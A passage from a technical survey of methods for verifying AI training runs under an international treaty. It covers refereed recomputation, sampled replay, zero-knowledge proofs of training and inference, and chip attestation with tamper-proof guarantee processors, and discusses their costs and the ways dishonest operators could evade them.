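Recomputing even a single training step of a large model is too much work for a small machine. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which the judge, called a referee, recalculates at most one operation within a step. A client gives the same job to at least two companies. The referee will accept the correct result if at least one company is honest, but will accept a wrong one if they are all dishonest.

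Each company saves N snapshots and sends their hashes to the referee, who finds the first snapshot where the hashes differ. The companies then rerun the training between that snapshot and the previous one, saving N snapshots within it, and repeat this until they reach a single step. With N = 100, three rounds are enough for a run of 890,000 steps, and each company repeats only about 1% of its training. With N = 20, they need five rounds and repeat a little over 5%.

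Arun and colleagues estimate that storing 20 snapshots of a Llama model with 8 billion weights would take a few hundred gigabytes, and storing 100 would take a few terabytes, counting only the weights at 32 bits each. The running averages kept by Adam, a widely used optimiser, take up twice as much space as the weights, so complete snapshots would need about three times as much storage.

Once the dispute has narrowed to one step, the companies hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in it. The commitment to each step already covers these hashes, so neither company can change them. The referee looks for the first operation on which the companies disagree. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the starting snapshot or to an earlier operation on which they agreed.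 The referee has to recalculate the operation only if they agree on the inputs and disagree on the output. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, and the referee can split large operations further.

This could be valuable for a treaty, because a machine that does so little can be much simpler than a training cluster, and both sides could inspect it more thoroughly. It works only if honest companies get the same result down to the last bit. To ensure this, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of operations that always add in the same order. When the chip multiplies two tables of numbers, it can calculate many entries of the result at once, but it adds the products within each entry one after another. This method needs no rounding log. Arun and colleagues argue that it is safer than the rounding method, which relies on differences between chips' results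 staying within the bits that rounding removes.

Fixing the order slows the chips down. The slowdown they measured, compared with NVIDIA's optimised operations in the PyTorch framework, varied a great deal:

| Model | Task | NVIDIA chip | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | T4, 16 GB | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
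| Llama, 1 billion weights | Training | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Even the best of these results would stretch a 30-day run to 50 days. Since a second company has to do the same work, the total would be about 3.3 times the chip time of one ordinary run. The overhead is lower on large tables of numbers than on small ones, so it may be lower for larger models.

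All these tests used a single chip and 32-bit numbers. Large runs usually spread each step over thousands of chips and use 16-bit numbers, for which chips follow a common standard less consistently. Arun and colleagues expect fixing the order to work for sums across a network too, but they left this to future work. Gensyn, the company behind the protocol, has since announced in *Verde Verification System In Production* that the protocol is in use. Neither that announcement nor Gensyn's OPEN-1B release is a test on a frontier training run.

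### What a sample can miss

In both methods, someone repeats the whole run, which exposes even one false step. A treaty verifier that did the same would need about as much computing power as all the operators it checks. It would need far less if it replayed only a sample. Rerunning 1% of the training for the 100-billion-weight model in the worked example takes 9 × 10²² FLOP, which 88 H100s could do in a month at 40% utilisation.

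Rechecking a random sample of segments usually misses rare cheating. If one of a run's 10,000 segments is false, a verifier who rechecks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and would have to recheck 9,500 for a 95% chance. Sampling therefore works well only against cheating that has to be spread over many segments, such as using forbidden data throughout a run.

One false segment can hide more training than all the other segments contain. Suppose the operator secretly trains a model for months, then inserts its weights into a declared run as the result of an ordinary segment. Every later segment is genuine, so it passes when the verifier reruns it. Random sampling would miss the insertion 99% of the time.

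Choi and colleagues' tests would probably catch this trick, since they detected a join between two runs. They could still miss a modest amount of data added in only a few segments.

Sampling takes less computation when the segments are shorter. If 3% of a run is false, 100 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding some of it, whether each check covers 250 steps or just one. Saving all the weights after every step would take far too much storage, but the operator could save only a hash of them. If the verifier then chose a step, the operator would regenerate its starting weights from the last full snapshot before it. The training must be exactly reproducible, or the regenerated weights wouldn't match the hash.

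### Would a whole fleet have to change its software?

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, proposes a system for rival states centered on replay. The operator commits to records of what the cluster did, mostly captured by network taps, and the two sides recompute random samples in an environment with no outside connection.

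One critic of the proposal objects that exact replay requires the entire software stack to be repeatable, including the training framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler, every custom kernel and the data pipeline. Some operations have no repeatable version. Chip makers keep much of the code closed, so an operator can't fix it, and any update could break reproducibility without warning. The operator would have to freeze its software or retest it after every change.

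The critic adds that the slowdown would affect honest operators as well as dishonest ones. If monitored chips are much slower or can't run the best software, companies and governments have a reason to move their work to unmonitored chips. A 67% slowdown on every run would be large enough to give them that reason.

The system's designer replies that identical results under fixed conditions are already normal, at least when models process users' text. They describe the inference code of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 as fully repeatable, even when other users' requests are in the same batch. Developers want repeatability for their own reasons, since unexplained differences can make reinforcement learning unstable. In the designer's tests, only operations that add numbers in whatever order they arrive gave truly unpredictable results.

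This suggests an easier remedy than rewriting every operation. The operator avoids adding numbers in the order they arrive, and records whatever else determines the order of addition, such as the kernels, the batch size and how the work is divided among chips. The trusted machine then adds in the same order, even if it uses a different type of chip. The operator wouldn't need a rounding log, and the designer expects the records to reveal very little about the operator's methods.

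The critic accepted the argument for inference but not for training, where repeatability isn't the default. A training step depends on earlier steps only through the weights and the state of the optimiser and random number generator. A complete snapshot contains all of these, so the critic went too far in claiming that this dependence rules out using samples to check training with little compute. It is still unproven that an operator can make a run on thousands of chips repeatable at an acceptable speed.

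The designer advises starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready, which supports this reading. Amodo Design, a company that Thomas Milton co-founded, published a note in June 2026 on algorithms for verifying both inference and training, and is working on several parts of the proposed system. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the verification tools are not ready to deploy.

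Exact replay allows no tolerance, so a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a faulty chip makes an honest segment fail. False accusations may end the agreement if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, but routinely dismissing mismatches lets an operator pass off cheating as malfunction. Narrowing a mismatch to one operation, as Verde does, should help, because one wrong bit in one output looks like a fault, while a different batch of training data is much harder to explain that way. The two sides would still have to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches and when to stop.

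### Who owns the trusted machine

Whoever reruns a segment needs its data and weights, which the operator wants to keep secret. This makes both Verde and the method of Srivastava and colleagues unsuitable for two rival governments. Srivastava and colleagues have an auditor that everyone trusts do the rerun, and they acknowledge that a company with secret weights will accept only an auditor it is willing to share them with. In Verde, the referee computes very little, but it has access to the training data and starting weights, and at least one other company has to repeat the entire job.

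Shavit's neutral cluster shows the verifier only whether a transcript passed, but both sides have to trust its chips. The working paper tries to avoid this by repeating the sampled work on several independently built machines. The operator and the verifier each supply some of the machines, which sit in a sealed environment inside the operator's data centre. Both sets do the same work, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the operator's hardware. Outside the environment, the verifier receives hashes and a result in an agreed format, but never the data or weights.

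The fast chips that do the rerun don't have to be trustworthy. A much simpler device gives them the inputs but withholds the operator's declared result, then compares that result with theirs. A compromised chip therefore can't copy the expected answer. This again requires exact reproducibility, because the two sides' machines would otherwise produce different results even when both sides were honest.

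The verifier's machines handle the operator's secrets and might leak them. The operator therefore receives a copy of everything these machines send out, recomputes it, and passes the signal through its own equipment to remove any information hidden in its timing or light. Even a deliberately failed check could convey one bit of information, so the two sides would agree on how many failures to allow before they investigate. The sealed environment might fit into three server racks, which would make it far easier to guard than a whole data centre.

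## Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show that a statement about the training is true without revealing anything else about the data or weights, and without a trusted machine to rerun the training. The operator, who already has the data and weights, produces the proof as a small file that the verifier can check on an ordinary computer. Producing such a proof for training still takes far too much computing power.

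### What the operator proves

The operator first gives the verifier commitments to the training data, the code and settings, and the starting weights. After training, it adds a commitment to the final weights. If w₀ stands for the starting weights and B₁, B₂ and so on for the batches in their declared order, a run of T steps is

wₜ = Step(wₜ₋₁, Bₜ), for t = 1, 2, …, T,

where Step is one round of the declared training code. The proof shows that the operator has files that match all the commitments, and that T steps of this code lead from the committed starting weights to the committed final ones.

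A proof of every step is much stronger than a random sample of replays. The operator can't insert secretly trained weights into the middle of the run, because no declared step produces them. The starting weights need a separate rule, such as a formula that generates them from an agreed random seed. Otherwise the operator could start from a model it had already trained.

### One step as a list of equations

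To prove a calculation, the operator turns it into equations. It then convinces the verifier that it has values for all the intermediate variables that satisfy every equation, without revealing those values (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

Take a model with a single weight, w = 2, and one training example with input x = 3 and correct answer y = 5. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weight, is 0.1. In the forward pass, the model predicts p = wx = 6, so its error is e = p − y = 1. If the loss is e²/2, the backward pass finds that the loss changes with the weight at a rate of g = ex = 3. The update gives a new weight of w′ = w − 0.1g = 1.7. The whole step comes down to four equations:

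p = wx, e = p − y, g = ex, w′ = w − 0.1g.

An operator who claims that the new weight is 1.8 can't find values of p, e and g that satisfy all four.

A real step has the same three parts, but w and x are replaced by huge tables of numbers, and an optimiser such as Adam also needs square roots and division. At the batch size of Apertus, one step of the 100-billion-weight model in the worked example takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Checking the equations one at a time would take a verifier as much work as repeating the step.

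A verifier can use randomness to check a calculation with less work than repeating it. If the operator claims that multiplying tables A and B gives table C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. For tables with n rows and n columns, this takes about n² operations instead of n³, and a wrong C almost never passes. Many proof systems use sumcheck, a more powerful test of the same kind, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ᵏ terms to k short rounds of questions and answers, or about 30 rounds for a billion terms. The operator can derive the random questions from a hash of its own earlier answers, so it can produce the proof without contacting the verifier.

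Most of this saving goes to the verifier. The operator's machine still has to go through every term in the first round, half as many in the second, and so on. The arithmetic is simple, but it involves an enormous amount of data.

Some operations in a neural network are neither sums nor products. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduces a special proof for ReLU and its counterpart in the backward pass. In other systems, the operator proves that each pair of input and output values appears in a table of permitted pairs.

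These shortcuts need exact arithmetic, in which the order of addition makes no difference. The systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers, for example by storing 1.7 as 17 with an agreed scale of ten. But GPUs usually train with floating-point numbers and round as they go, so the proof covers a calculation close but not identical to the one the chips performed.

### Joining the steps

If the operator proves each step separately, the verifier can check that the final weights of one step are the starting weights of the next, but a run of 890,000 steps would need 890,000 proofs. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by making each proof cover both the current step and the validity of the previous proof, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) describes. This is possible because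 checking a proof is a calculation, which the operator can turn into equations like any other. The verifier needs only the last proof, whose size doesn't depend on the number of steps.

Another method proves each training step separately, then merges the proofs. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof of one step is about 220 kilobytes, so 10,000 of them would total 2.2 gigabytes, but merging reduces this to 2.6 megabytes. The final proof for the whole run is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in less than a fifth of a second.

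### What stays outside the proof

The commitment to the data ties the proof to a specific file, however the operator describes it. If the operator says the file is a web crawl with hazardous biology removed, the proof shows only that the training used that file. Somebody still has to read the file or run a program on it to check that the hazardous biology was removed.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) suggests doing this inside the proof. The operator would prove what share of randomly chosen dataset entries a public classifier flags, without showing the entries to the verifier. If the classifier flags none of 10,000 entries, the verifier can be 95% confident that it would flag less than about 0.03% of the dataset. In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, that could still be about 4.5 billion tokens. The classifier might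 also miss text that the operator has encoded or disguised.

The proof also cannot rule out another run, such as the one that trained the undeclared 20-billion-weight model in the worked example. It covers only one calculation, which would give the same result on any chips and at any time.

### The largest proofs of training so far

In 2023, separate teams published proofs of training for neural networks and for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Sun and colleagues' neural-network system took tens of seconds to prove the forward and backward passes for a network with 10 million weights, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025).

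Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on a version of VGG-11, an image classifier, that also had 10 million weights. Each step took about 15 minutes to prove, which *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) puts at 24 times faster than general-purpose methods of chaining proofs. The proof was 1.63 megabytes. At 15 minutes per step, proving 890,000 steps would take about 25 years, even though this model is 10,000 times smaller than the one in the worked example.

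Later systems handled larger models by proving less of the training. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers a form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the weights of a finished model unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The proof covers the forward pass, backward pass and update, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives a proving time of 122 to 249 seconds per step on one A100, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Committing to the values takes another 156 to 554 seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports 16.8 seconds per step in its smallest setting, so 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. Neither proof covers how the original model was pretrained.

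The certificate in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) leaves out even more, covering only the outcome of training and not the backward pass or the optimiser. It takes about a minute or less to produce. The tests used the dimensions of real models with artificial inputs. Such a certificate can't replace a transcript, because the backward pass and the update connect the data to the weights.

### FlashProve

Proofs of inference have advanced much further than proofs of training. On 2 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that lets a company prove that a specific committed model produced a given reply. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Roy Rinberg and colleagues present it mainly as protection against services that secretly substitute a cheaper model. They add that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on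 the pace of AI development.

They tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving, on one H100 with 24 processor cores | About 110 tokens per second |
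| Size of the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check the proof, without a GPU | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Time to commit to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| GPU time compared with ordinary processing | About 72 times as much; 94 times at the heaviest load |

FlashProve proves 110 tokens per second, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which cites Anthropic's technical report.

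The model's total size somewhat overstates the achievement, since the work per token depends mostly on the 17 billion active weights. *Sable* (2026) presents another system for proving inference and compares it with FlashProve. Per active weight and token, FlashProve takes about as long as Sable does on models that use all their weights, so a proof for a model with 400 billion active weights would probably take more than 20 times as long per token.

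FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Its proofs are for a whole-number version of the model, which doesn't always choose the same words as the ordinary version. *Sable* cites Anthropic's own figures, in which the whole-number model's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

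If these differences occurred independently at 6.8% of positions, a 100-token reply would have less than one chance in a thousand of matching throughout. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* describes a test in which none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference fully matched those of the whole-number model. A company would therefore have to serve the whole-number model itself to give customers an exact proof.

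Such differences would build up over a long training run, as rounding differences did in Jia and colleagues' experiments, so a proof computed in whole numbers would probably end with different weights from those the GPUs produced. The operator would have to use the whole-number weights as its model, or train in whole numbers from the start.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a separate proposal for checking inference, works with ordinary floating-point numbers and also hides the architecture. To do so, it checks only a sample of the work and allows a certified tolerance. As with recomputation, an operator may therefore cheat within the tolerance or in the unsampled work.

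The verifying party also has to trust the software that checks the proofs. Rinberg and colleagues used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is secure and to write a slow reference verifier. The fast verifier, written in C++, agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof but has no such guarantee. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code. Two rival states would want to settle whether they match first, because one bug in the software could let a false proof through.

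### What the same cost would mean for training

Nobody has measured FlashProve's overhead on training, but its factor of 72 is a useful benchmark. *FlashProve-Next* explains that the factor is relative to prefill, the stage in which a model processes many prompt tokens at once. Training also processes many tokens at once, so it resembles prefill more than generating a reply one token at a time.

The declared run in the worked example takes 10,000 H100s a little over 26 days. If proving a step took 72 times as much chip time as running it, the same chips would need more than five years to prove the whole run. Proving a random 1% of the steps would take another 19 days and add about 72% to the cost of the run. The chips could do this work later, so training wouldn't have to wait, but the operator would still have to pay for the extra chip time.

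An operator willing to spend only 5% extra could prove about one step in 1,440, or 618 of the run's 890,000 steps. By the sampling formula, that gives a 95% chance of finding a false step only if at least 0.5% of all steps are false. Those steps could contain 73 billion tokens of undeclared data. The table compares this with two higher estimates of the cost of proving, the factor of about 1,000 for VeriLoRA and Baker and colleagues' estimate of about 500,000 for training:

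| Cost of proving a step, relative to running it | Extra cost of proving 1% of steps | Steps that 5% extra would cover | Share of false steps needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 72% | 618 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000% | 45 | 6.5% |
| 500,000 | 500,000% | Less than one | Sampling impossible |

The factor for training could be well above 72. FlashProve covers only the forward pass, on a model whose weights have been compressed to four bits each. Training needs more precise numbers, a backward pass and an optimiser. However, the comparison is with fast 8-bit inference, and ordinary 16-bit training is slower, which would make the proof's relative overhead smaller.

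Committing to new weights would add only about 0.2% to the cost of the run if the operator proved 1% of the steps and made two commitments for each proved step. The weights change at every step, and FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to them, but a training step with 16.8 million tokens is much more work than a commitment.

### A design for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab and Sorbonne University in Paris published their design in June 2026. They set two requirements that no existing proof of training meets. The checks should slow training by less than 10%, because developers won't accept doubling the cost of a frontier run. The proof should also cover the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs actually perform.

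In one design, the operator commits to the data, starting weights and training procedure in advance. The verifier picks random entries from the dataset, and the operator proves one complete training step on them, which ties the declared procedure to a real calculation. During the run, the chips hash six tables of intermediate values per layer at every step, while devices on the network record the traffic between machines. Without this independent record of the traffic, the operator could invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never took place.

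When the verifier challenges a step, the operator reruns it on its own GPUs and feeds the intermediate values to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that proves another program ran correctly. The virtual machine checks that the values match the earlier hashes and recalculates only a random selection of them, with the same rounding as the GPU. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations, so recalculating every value would be far too slow.

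For each large multiplication, the verifier selects 4,605 entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that this sample misses them all is about 10⁻²⁰. But if just one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the sample has only a 37% chance of finding an error. Because the verifier also challenges only some of the steps, a single false step can go undetected, as it can in recomputation.

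The design can also enforce a compute threshold. The operator commits to a maximum number of FLOP before training, and each step proof includes a running total that must stay below it. The total covers only the declared run, so the threshold doesn't limit other work on the cluster.

Much of this is still theoretical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training exactly repeatable slowed a Llama model with 7 billion weights by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight H100s. Their hashing program added 1.6% to 3.3%, which they expect to reduce to between 0.5% and 1.5%. They estimate a total slowdown of about 2% to 10% for a model with 405 billion weights, excluding the extra slowdown when the chips within a machine split up individual layers, as is common in large runs. They say their targets for proving full-scale pretraining have not yet been measured.

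They list 13 open problems and consider a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass the riskiest. If it turned out to be impossible at a useful scale, they would have to redesign the protocol. They write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for even a million weights. This contradicts their account of zkDL and VeriLoRA, unless they mean a proof of native floating-point arithmetic, which neither system provides.

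The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. These gaps matter more each year, since many leading models are already of this last kind and developers rely increasingly on reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about three years, which would be mid-2029, if work on the open problems proceeds in parallel. They prefer this approach to special verification chips, which they think would take six to ten years to develop and deploy.

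## Hardware that reports what it ran

A chip can provide evidence about what it ran by signing a statement about the software loaded on it, a process called attestation. Attestation doesn't require rerunning the training and takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier has to trust the chip, and therefore the company that made it.

Attestation came to AI chips for commercial reasons. A hospital that rents a GPU from a cloud company, for example, wants assurance that the company can't read its patients' records. NVIDIA sells this protection as "confidential computing" and describes the H100 as the first GPU to support it.

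### From a fused key to a signed report

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a white paper for NVIDIA, describes the process. During manufacture, the company burns a private key, a secret number unique to each chip, into tiny fuses. It then destroys its copies of the private key and keeps the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. NVIDIA also issues a certificate showing that the public key belongs to a chip it made.

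When the chip starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It also takes measurements, mostly hashes of the firmware and records of its configuration.

To request a report, the verifier sends a random number of at least 128 bits. The chip puts this number and the measurements into the report, then signs the report with a second key. It generates this key at each full reset and certifies it with the fused key. Since the number is new each time, the operator can't reuse a report from when the chip was running approved software.

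The verifier then checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA, that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them, and that the report contains the right random number. Finally, it compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for that chip model and driver version. NVIDIA runs an online service for these checks. Customers can also do them locally, but may then miss a recent revocation.

The GPU's report covers NVIDIA's own software, but the training program starts on the server's ordinary processor. It can run there in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor signs its own report, which includes a hash of what it loaded into that area, so checking one server takes both kinds of report. According to Intel, if the server has an Intel processor, Intel's service checks the processor's report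 and NVIDIA's service checks the GPU's.

### A genuine chip, loaded code and a completed run

Suppose the operator of the 10,000-H100 cluster says it trained its 100-billion-weight model with version 12 of its training program, which the verifier has read and approved. One of the servers returns valid reports.

| Statement | Evidence in the reports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU is a genuine H100. | A signature that leads back to NVIDIA's certificate | What the GPU is running |
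| The server loaded version 12. | A hash that matches version 12 | How long the program ran, and on which data |
| The server helped train this model on these 15 trillion tokens. | None | Everything |

NVIDIA claims only that attestation proves that the hardware is genuine and the firmware is authentic. The attestation reports would look the same if version 12 had crashed after a minute or trained on a different dataset.

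The program itself has to keep records to show that the run took place. Version 12 could hash each batch, its settings, the starting weights and every snapshot, then sign the results with a key that exists only inside the protected memory. A verifier who knows which code the server loaded has reason to trust its records. Liu and Sharma's recorder could run this way. The program must also block any further code from loading during the run, so engineers who want to fix a bug before it ends need approval for version 13.

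Each server also has to verify the other servers' reports before it exchanges data with them, and encrypt the exchange. H100s usually sit eight to a server, so the cluster has about 1,250 servers, and all of them contribute to every optimiser step. If an unchecked machine could join, the operator could use it to feed in weights trained elsewhere. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers this as encrypted cluster formation. It also covers a declared map of which chip does which part of the calculation, and a way to count FLOP across many chips.

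Whenever a hardware failure forces a restart, the program has to confirm that it is loading the snapshot it last saved. Otherwise, the operator could substitute another. If the run restarts every four hours and each restart resets all the GPUs, a 26-day run produces 156 restarts and 1.56 million GPU reports. Software can check that many, but the verifier also needs a rule for missing reports, since some will be lost by accident.

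None of this covers undeclared work. The operator can switch an H100's confidential mode off, use the chip for something else, and switch it on again.

### What current chips and software report

Nertney writes that the H100 calculates as fast in confidential mode as in normal mode. However, encryption limits the connection between the CPU and the GPU to about 4 gigabytes per second and slows exchanges between GPUs. That is a disadvantage for large training runs because their chips exchange data at every step.

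Sources disagree about whether the protection works for several GPUs at once. Nertney describes a mode that assigns several H100s to one protected virtual machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that current versions do not support multi-GPU work, and Ansari (2026) repeats this in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. They may disagree partly because Nertney was describing an early release. Even the mode Nertney describes covers only one server, far fewer than a training cluster uses.

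NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin platform goes further, with confidential computing that covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. VentureBeat reports that the rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection inside it. A cluster of 10,000 such GPUs would fill 139 racks, so the links between racks matter too. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists network cards and switches that can attest to their own firmware. These features would help servers check each other, but the record of the training would still have to come from the training software.

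Confidential computing can also make verification harder. The H100 has counters that track FLOP, memory use and traffic between chips, and Ansari notes that a chip maker could adapt them for governance. But NVIDIA disables the chip's performance counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing. A treaty would need firmware that gives the counts only to an approved program.

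Lucid Computing offers monitoring software that builds on these chips, and the claims about it here are the company's own. Lucid's *Confidential Computing & TEEs* claims that attestation proves which code is running, where it is running, and that the operator's checking programs are active. In the system Lucid describes, each signed record refers to the one before it, so a verifier can notice a gap. After a restart, the new chain of records points back to the old one. A training run would need the same continuity, but Lucid's documentation describes handling requests to an AI system rather than training one.

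A firmware report alone can't verify a chip's location, because the chip's signature is the same in any country. One method is for a nearby server to send the chip a challenge and time the answer. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. An operator can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner than this limit allows. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes methods of this kind as the most promising.

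### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, James Petrie and three colleagues propose hardware designed for verification from the start. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the paper. They would place each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could also observe part of the AI chip's internal state.

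In the worked example, the guarantee processors could hash the training data as it arrives, count the arithmetic operations and sign the results. They could combine their records across the cluster and report only that a model took less than an agreed number of FLOP. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds training techniques to the properties that hardware might report. A guarantee processor that accounts for all of a chip's work could also support negative claims, such as that the chip trained no other model.

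If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the keys. The circuit could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing fuses. The designers keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The same device can verify claims or enforce rules. To enforce a rule, it might stop a training run above a compute threshold unless the developer has added certain safety features. A group of states could control the rules, with each change needing signatures from most of them.

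IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues for the same combination of enclosure and processor and warns that without security in the hardware, there are many cheap ways to tamper with monitoring.

Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip. The processor would have a lot of data to handle. According to NVIDIA, each Rubin GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes with others in its rack every second, which is 18 times the size of the 100-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight. Putting several chips in one enclosure, which Petrie and colleagues allow for, would reduce this load. If the enclosure held a whole rack, the processor would handle only the traffic that leaves the rack, about 0.2 terabytes per second for each GPU.

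The guarantee processor also can't detect what people do with a result. When a model searches for software flaws, the computation may be identical whether the operator plans to fix or exploit them.

Petrie and colleagues suggest starting with existing parts. A custom network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. They are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules.

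### How far the hardware had come by 2026

In April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had manufactured the guarantee-processor design or tested it against physical attacks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists the enclosure and the processor as future projects. Some building blocks exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, open-source designs for the security component that starts a chip and checks its firmware.

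Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". "Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype. The table gives the ratings most relevant to verifying training, and shows which mechanisms Ansari places at the core of treaty verification:

| Mechanism | Rating | Core of treaty verification |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable | Yes |
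| Attestation with existing commercial features | Near-term | No |
| Attestation of AI workloads, secure enough for governance | Requires R&D | No |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires R&D | Yes |
| Proof-of-training | Requires R&D | Yes |
| Claims verified by a guarantee processor | Requires R&D | Yes |

Only inspection is ready among the mechanisms in the table that a treaty would need most. The ratings come from one researcher's reading of the public literature, so secret government or company projects may be further along. A prototype of one part would not change this assessment much, since a treaty needs the whole system to withstand a state's attempts to defeat it.

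Development would take 18 months to four years, according to estimates Ansari cites, and deploying enough chips would take another four years. If work began in April 2026, enough chips would be in place between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari expects the small group of companies that make advanced chips to stay dominant until sometime between 2032 and 2036. After that, governments could no longer get the new parts into most chips by regulating a few manufacturers, so there is little time to delay development, though all these dates are rough.

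### When one side makes the chips

A cloud customer can usually assume that the cloud company guards its building and that the chip maker has no interest in helping the cloud company cheat. Neither assumption holds between rival states, because the operator being checked controls the building and the chip maker may answer to one of the two governments.

In 2025 researchers published physical attacks on trusted execution environments, and the makers replied that these products are not meant to stop attackers with physical access to a machine. NVIDIA's 2023 white paper had already excluded "sophisticated physical attacks" on the H100. That may be acceptable in a commercial cloud, but under a treaty the party the verifier suspects has the machines and the time to study them.

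Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. A state laboratory might defeat one chip, but defeating thousands would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors might find traces of the work. This is convincing for a large hidden run, since the operator in the earlier example, who used 1,170 chips for a month, would have to forge reports from all of them. The argument is less convincing for provenance, because a single corrupted server could send false updates that distort the whole model. The verifier would still need to replay some of the training, and could easily miss a brief intervention.

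The chip maker is harder to check than the operator. NVIDIA certifies the H100's keys, signs its firmware, publishes the expected measurements and decides which certificates to revoke. A Chinese verifier inspecting an American cluster would have to trust that NVIDIA had not certified a fake chip or signed special firmware at its government's request. Adding Intel's report hardly helps, since Intel is American too. An American verifier would have the same doubts about a cluster built from Huawei's chips. An honest Chinese operator using NVIDIA's chips could also fail a check only because NVIDIA had revoked the chips' certificates.

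These worries became public in 2025. That May, Foster (2025), a member of the US Congress, proposed in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* that AI chips have time-limited licences and circuits that prove their location, to prevent smuggling. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them.

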